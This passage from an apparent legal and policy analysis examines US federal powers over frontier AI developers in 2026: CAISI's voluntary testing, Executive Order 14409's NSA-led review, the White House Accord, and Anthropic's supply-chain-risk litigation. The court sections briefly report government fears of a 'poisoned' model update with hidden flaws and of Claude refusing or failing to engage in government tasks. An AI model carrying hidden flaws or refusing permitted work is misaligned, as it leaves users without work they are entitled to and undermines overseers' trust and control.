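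CAISI can mostly stay below the ten-party limit. It has announced agreements with five developers and can send all five the same questions, or put any number of questions to a single company. But OMB counts everyone an agency asks within 12 months, so writing to five companies in March and five more in September would reach the limit. OMB also presumes that a request to all or most of an industry involves ten or more parties, even if the industry is smaller than that. Five companies may well be most of the frontier AI industry in the United States, in which case CAISI would have to rebut the presumption.

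The act applied to the Commerce Department's abandoned rule under Biden's order, since OMB treats any reporting duty in a general regulation as covered. The act mattered more for that rule than it does for CAISI, because it protects people from punishment for ignoring an information request that needed approval and did not get it, and CAISI could not punish a developer anyway.

Testing itself probably falls outside the act. OMB's rules do not count product samples, or facts that agency staff observe directly, as information. A model lent to CAISI closely resembles a product sample, and recording its answers to CAISI's prompts resembles direct observation. The act therefore mainly restricts CAISI's ability to ask developers questions that testing cannot answer.

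Congress also exempted intelligence activities, so the NSA might be able to send a dozen developers the same questionnaire without OMB's approval if it did so as part of its intelligence work. CAISI would need that approval, and developers could ignore a questionnaire from either one.

### The powers NIST has over fallen buildings

Congress has given NIST strong compulsory powers to investigate building failures, so CAISI's reliance on voluntary agreements does not follow from NIST being a laboratory.

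NIST had been able to study structural failures since the 1980s, but only with the cooperation of whoever held the evidence. The limits of that became obvious after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers studying the collapse of the World Trade Center struggled to get the buildings' plans, and scrap yards had recycled much of the steel before anyone could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2002. The act lets NIST's director send a team after a building failure that has killed many people or could have done so, within 48 hours if possible. NIST can do the following for such an investigation, and CAISI can do much less:

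| | NIST after a building failure | CAISI with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Enter the site on showing credentials and written notice | Visit if the developer invites it |
| Records | Inspect design, construction and maintenance records | Read what the developer shares |
| Physical or technical tests | Test and remove materials from the building | Test models that are on loan, on sale or free to download |
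| Testimony | Summon witnesses and put them under oath | Talk to staff who agree to talk |
| Refusal | The Attorney General can go to court, and defying the judge is contempt | No legal penalty |
| Fixing the problem | Recommend changes | Recommend changes |

The investigators in the last row can compel information but can only recommend changes, because Congress expressly denied NIST any authority to make anyone adopt a building standard. NIST has used the act after the Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003, the Joplin tornado in 2011, Hurricane Maria in 2017 and the collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartments in Florida in 2021. A power to compel information does not have to come with a power to regulate, although people arguing about AI often link the two.

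The act is a much better template for investigating AI accidents than for testing models before release. A team can deploy only after a building has failed, when there is a site to examine, there are victims, and the public wants answers. A similar law for AI could have been used in 2026, after an AI agent gave the Philadelphia police false information about a murder they had not solved. Investigators could have demanded the agent's logs and questioned the engineers under oath. But the law would not help with a model that has not yet been released or hurt anyone. To test such a model, CAISI would need something closer to the regular access that safety inspectors have to a working plant. Developers would oppose this more strongly because it would apply to all of them all the time.

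### CAISI in late 2026

The usefulness of the agreements depends on the office that runs them, and CAISI has had a bad year. Congress allots it $10 million annually, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer put this year's total nearer $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By Transformer's count, UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff.

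Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, though it may report its findings privately or in classified form. Both institutes had almost no legal power over these companies, so differences in money and staff are a more likely explanation for the gap than differences in law.

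CAISI has no permanent director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and left in July. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, would take over as acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The White House also had it take down the May announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements, according to Hindustan Times. Removing the announcement did not itself cancel the agreements, and CAISI kept testing models internally.

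The halt on publishing was not complete. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out six days later. The White House's restrictions may have had some effect even on what CAISI published about foreign models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and he asked for the reasons by 1 September. In November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

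CAISI's results have been delayed before. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed in the Commerce Department for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Publication matters more for CAISI than for an agency with subpoena power, because a public report is nearly the only action CAISI can take that a developer might fear.

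White House control has since become more direct. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear that political staff could alter or bury findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, and both views could easily be right.

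The change gives CAISI no new legal power, but it may make developers less willing to say no. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. A company that turned down a small laboratory in 2024 risked very little, but if it turned down CAISI now, officials who can influence a defense contract or propose an order for a special report might hear about it.

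## Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put national security agencies in charge of a new review of advanced AI models and left NIST, CAISI's parent, as one of several offices they consult. The review goes further than the reporting duty President Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act, because it involves giving the government the model itself. But Trump's order names no statute as a source of power over developers, and they can decline every part of the review.

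### The order clause by clause

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the government's own computers. It directs agencies to strengthen federal networks and to form a Treasury-led clearinghouse that finds and patches software flaws in "voluntary collaboration" with industry. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers the review of models.

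Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

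Read literally, that phrase lets the director choose the threshold. Commentators take it to cover individual models too, and Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the NSA has the final say on which ones qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency writes and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors.

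Secrecy also makes planning harder for companies. Under Biden's order, a developer could work out for itself whether a training run would pass 10^26 operations. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the NSA's classified criteria. The threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

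Section 3(b) told the same departments to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development is covered. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order.

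The order does not specify what kind of access the government gets. It could mean the version customers use, one with the safeguards removed, or something deeper. Officials seem to have wanted more access than they had been getting. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who had seen a draft and who said that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to take the tool and test it themselves. The order does not mention training data either, though the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about it, model architecture, and red-team results.

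Finally, developers and officials are to choose the trusted partners together. These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access to a covered model so that they can fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. There are no public criteria for choosing them. Early access could be commercially valuable, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede that it gives officials a way to favour some companies over others, though they think this drawback is worth accepting.

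Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

### How the order got its final form

Officials had considered a system much closer to licensing. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws at unusual speed, had alarmed the White House that spring. In early May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and Congress gave the agency the power to refuse. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's comments inside the administration (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

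It is unclear whether a mandatory draft ever existed. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported from leaks that the order could force developers to hand over models 90 days before launch. Görgen writes that officials rewrote the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, which implies that an earlier version lacked the ban, though that version may not have been mandatory. The draft that leaked in full, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, proposed voluntary access up to 90 days before launch and already contained the clause against mandatory licensing.

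Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, with some company executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that he thought the order "could've been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, had phoned him that morning and reportedly told him of industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called as well. But The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk says Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that Meta gives a similar account of Zuckerberg's call.

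Trump signed the order 12 days later. Section 3 matched the leaked draft almost word for word, except that the 90-day window had become 30 days. Some companies had wanted 14, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Some of that pressure came from Trump's own supporters, as Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to require testing.

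Shortening the period from 90 days to 30 did not change anyone's legal duties, because a company could refuse either. It did make agreeing much less burdensome. Most developers would have had a good reason to stay out if taking part meant losing three months while rivals released new models every few weeks.

### Ball and Frazier's case against mandatory vetting

Four weeks before the signing, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires*, published in Lawfare, that the president could not make such a review mandatory. Dean Ball is a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. They considered three national security statutes that might support compulsory vetting: the Defense Production Act, IEEPA (the emergency powers law behind the 2025 tariffs) and the Communications Act of 1934. They briefly dismissed the last two,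 arguing that forcing American companies into a review system would stretch both laws further than courts would accept.

Most of their argument concerns the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts, and Title III lets him pay for more production of critical goods. Neither is about inspecting products. Title VII, which they describe as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act, includes the power to gather information. That power is usually used to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any of the three titles.

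*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), by the legal research group LawAI, surveys statutes that officials might use and estimates how likely they are to use each one. It does not estimate the odds of a successful court challenge, because the outcome would depend too heavily on how officials used the power. That caution seems right, and it points to a weakness in Ball and Frazier's argument. They treat "vetting" as a single thing, but the Defense Production Act gives much stronger support for written questions than for tests on a developer's servers.

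The article is also wrong that Biden used the Act to require model testing, since his order only required companies to report tests they had chosen to run. The article's shortlist left out export control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models about six weeks later. Export controls do not undermine the article's conclusion, because they give officials bargaining power but no right to test a model.

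Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary system instead. A developer would lend CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical systems, it would tell CISA, whose director would decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". If so, the director could draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses. It is doubtful that a product launch can count as an "incident", although Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify.

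Proponents of voluntary testing expected developers to agree out of self-interest. If a company released a powerful hacking model days before an election and somebody then attacked the voting systems, the press would blame the company for skipping the test. The June order adopted the voluntary approach but gave the leading role to the NSA instead of CAISI.

### What the clause against licensing does

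Section 3(c) is a rule for interpreting the order. If an agency cited section 3 as authority to make the review compulsory, a developer could point to the clause and would almost certainly win. But the clause covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever authority Congress has given each agency, so the Commerce Department can still require an export licence for a model, and the Federal Trade Commission can still demand a special report.

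Developers also cannot enforce the clause in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no benefit that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that believed officials were running a disguised licensing system would have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act or the Constitution, and could use the clause only as supporting evidence.

A president can revoke or amend Executive Order 14409 at any time, without a vote or a public comment period. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The White House was already considering further orders by August, when The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers.

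Deleting the clause would not create a licensing power, though, because a new order would still need a statute behind it. The clause matters more inside the government. Because of it, agency lawyers know not to draft compulsory rules under this order, and a president who wanted mandatory review would have to remove it publicly. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the rest of section 3 nonetheless lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because the government will have a working benchmark, a threshold and experienced testers. If Congress then passed a law, the agencies could enforce it within weeks. The article describes the clause as added in June, but it was already in the May draft.

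### The unpublished framework

The departments had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was done, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The benchmark is classified but the framework apparently is not, though an official said this did not mean the White House would publish it, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* from the Croatian news site tportal.

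OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. More than ten companies attended. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said Trump's advisers told them that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House confirmed that only the companies present would get the details.

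The exemption for open-weight models leaves a large gap. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is arguably most useful for these models. The exemption also covers some of the companies least likely to volunteer for review, including the Chinese developers of the strongest open models.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework by 10 September. Companies have never agreed to the framework, and most cannot read it, so it does not bind them. A developer that signs an agreement under the framework might take on duties about confidentiality or timing, but those would come from the agreement. The secrecy mostly harms smaller companies, which have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms or whether their models are covered.

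### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the one-page White House Accord of 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised four layers of control over their own models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists them as internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The auditor therefore reports to the company, and the accord gives CAISI and the NSA no duties and no right to see the results.

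Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, which the White House announced and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

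A company that misses either date breaks no law and faces no penalty under the Accord, which suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into legislation. The one indirect route to enforcement is through the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has often done with privacy policies. The Commission would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead customers, which would be difficult for a commitment to "aim to" hold a meeting.

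For now, the law probably does more to restrict the signatories' cooperation than to require it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow development.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group is to coordinate federal policy, consult outsiders and write a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

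The force has no power to compel anyone, because a social media post confers no more power over private companies than an executive order does. A letter from the force asking for a developer's test results would be only a request. But if Ferguson's commission voted to require a special report on the same subject, the developer would have to answer, because the commission would be acting under its own statute.

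### The request to pause cryptography research

The most intrusive request reported that year concerned research rather than a finished model. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

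VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies stopped the work. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not announce a pause.

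Nothing in Executive Order 14409 supports such a request, because section 3 covers access to models before release, not which subjects a company may study. No statute clearly allows the NSA to halt private mathematical research. Export controls can restrict sharing technical information with foreigners, including foreign employees, and a 1951 law lets the government keep a patent application secret. Neither allows the government to order a company to stop studying a problem, and such an order would face serious First Amendment objections.

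The NSA has relied on consent in this field before. In the late 1970s it worried that academic cryptographers were publishing work that could help foreign governments. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, with the freedom to ignore the agency's advice.

OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to be careful, since a leak could have damaged the banks and websites that they and their customers depend on. They might have agreed to the NSA's request even if it had come from a university. But they knew that the government had blocked two of Anthropic's models in June, so it is unclear from the public record whether they agreed willingly or out of fear.

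### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

Several law firms expect federal contracts to turn the review into an obligation. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that the classified benchmark may inform future procurement standards. An agency could, for example, refuse to buy a covered model that the NSA had not tested. Contractors that build software on covered models would then need tested ones too, and private customers might start to ask for the same assurance. Ropes & Gray describes the risk as "voluntary today, baseline tomorrow" and compares it with California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state.

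The government is also becoming a more important customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer seeking those sales would find it awkward to refuse the NSA a month of testing.

There are good reasons to doubt that contracts will have this effect. The order contains no procurement condition, and such a condition would reach only companies that want to sell to the government. The memorandum also gives developers some leverage, because an agency that needs the best model cannot easily refuse it. Haug Partners doubts that developers competing fiercely for market share will see any reason to wait 30 days. Just Security's article adds that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign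 adversary, or changes its mind.

Contract pressure therefore seems likely to work best on the large American companies that already cooperate, and it would have little effect on other developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein described voluntary review as the ceiling of this administration's policy. They were writing about the cancelled draft, but their description still fits the law.

Since June, pressure on developers appears to have come more from the threat of other government powers than from contracts. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's work to a secret regulatory regime, but does not name the models or the legal basis. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's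 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

Ji's view is plausible, but no developer is publicly known to have tested it by refusing a review under the order. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the government invoked export controls after Anthropic decided to expand access to its models, and that nothing had previously indicated officials might use the controls that way. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a review is risky even though the order sets no penalty for it.

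Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August briefing to ask what standards it used to assess models and to call for public rules made with Congress. On the day the order was signed, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had welcomed the benchmarking and early government access and urged Congress to make both mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

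## The 2026 actions against Anthropic under other statutes

Anthropic refused a government demand in February 2026 and has been fighting the consequences in court since. In June, the Commerce Department separately used export law to block two of the company's newest models. Both times, officials relied on statutes Congress had written for other problems, mainly sabotaged equipment and exports that help foreign militaries.

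In two disputes with Anthropic, officials wanted to decide how the military could use the company's models and, later, who could have them at all. Testing was a side issue in both, but the disputes are the best evidence so far of what the executive branch can do to an AI developer under existing law.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and strikes targets without a person deciding.

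These limits caused no trouble for a long time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

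On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

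### The threat of a priority order

The Defense Production Act threat was based on Title I, which lets the government make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts. It had little to do with section 705, the information-gathering power behind President Biden's reporting requirement. The Pentagon routinely places priority orders under Title I for parts and materials, and wilfully refusing one is a crime.

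Under this theory, the Pentagon could order Claude on its own terms and Anthropic would have to deliver it. The government could fairly argue that such an order required no new product, because Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic would have been delivering the same Claude Gov under a different licence.

The theory's main weakness is that Title I governs which customer a company serves first, and it is much less clear that officials can use it to rewrite the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have tried both exceptions, since its policy for the department had always contained the two limits. If the department had wanted a model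 with different training, it would have been ordering a product that did not exist, and forcing engineers to create it would raise First Amendment objections. Hegseth's mention of other vendors had also undercut any claim that the country needed Claude in particular.

No court has ruled on the theory, because Hegseth never issued the order. An evaluation body might still be interested in it, since officials could try placing a paid priority order for a month of testing. Most developers would answer that they do not sell access to models with the safeguards removed. That answer would be harder to give for a company that already lends such models to CAISI, so its voluntary agreement might weaken its position.

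### Two designations

Anthropic publicly refused to accept the clause on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the heaviest users, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

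On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems when "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Under either law, the Secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

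Neither law entitles the government to anything from a company it excludes. Anthropic stood to lose sales, which it estimated at several billion dollars in 2026, but officials gained no right to its models, records or staff.

Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under § 4713, so Anthropic had to file two suits. It filed both on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

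### The ruling in California

Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favor on 27 August. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers had told the court that the § 3252 designation itself would not stop defense contractors from using Claude in their other work.

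Lin also held that the designation failed. Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had been openly arguing over a contract. The department had also skipped safeguards required by statute and by its own regulations. Its risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was then negotiating with Anthropic. The letters to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measure.

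The government's security argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and nobody rebutted it. The government's lawyers then argued that the danger was instead a future version with hidden flaws, a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model themselves, using prompts that imitate the department's real tasks, and that the department decides when to deploy it.

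Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. She held that Anthropic, as an American company with a large federal business, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

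Anthropic lost the claim that most resembled the steel companies' case against Truman. It argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the president to order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin rejected the claim because the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and because the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. A president has much stronger legal authority to tell his own departments what to stop buying than to take over a steel mill.

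Another part of the ruling is more useful to a developer that refuses an evaluator. The Administrative Procedure Act bars agencies from imposing sanctions that are not "authorized by law", and a nearby section bars unauthorized demands for information. Lin held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, violated the bar on sanctions when they cut Anthropic off. Together, the two provisions suggest that an agency without statutory authority can neither demand a model nor punish a company for withholding it. However, Lin applied the bar on sanctions because the agencies' orders violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, so a developer that quietly declined a test and lost a contract would have a weaker case.

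### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic to Anthropic. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. They contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

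On 25 September two of the three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and those limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the department had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

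Much of the ruling depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive. On that reading, training a model to refuse a task manipulates its design. This has wide implications because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

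Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats like sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product was different. She wrote that contractors would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed that it had other threats in mind.

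The two courts reached opposite results partly because the statutes differ:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law covers covert sabotage and Anthropic acted openly | Yes, because it trains limits into Claude |
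| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, it should have come first | Yes, it came promptly afterwards |
| Result | Designation void, with a permanent injunction | Designation valid |

The judges also differed on how much technical control Anthropic had over Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Claude Gov. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defense system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Both could be right, since Lin was describing the versions in use and Katsas was worried about what Anthropic might train into the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim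 about altering Claude Gov after deployment, but that the court thought Anthropic's control over training and updates was enough.

The Washington ruling currently matters more to defense contractors than the California injunction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) advises them to treat the § 4713 designation as an active requirement despite the injunction. In March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

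On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

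### Security reasons and the charge of retaliation

The government has a serious security argument. Armed forces have to know that their tools will work, and a commander cannot negotiate with a software company during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

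The incidents behind the argument are less alarming in detail. Lin's order describes one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with another vendor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

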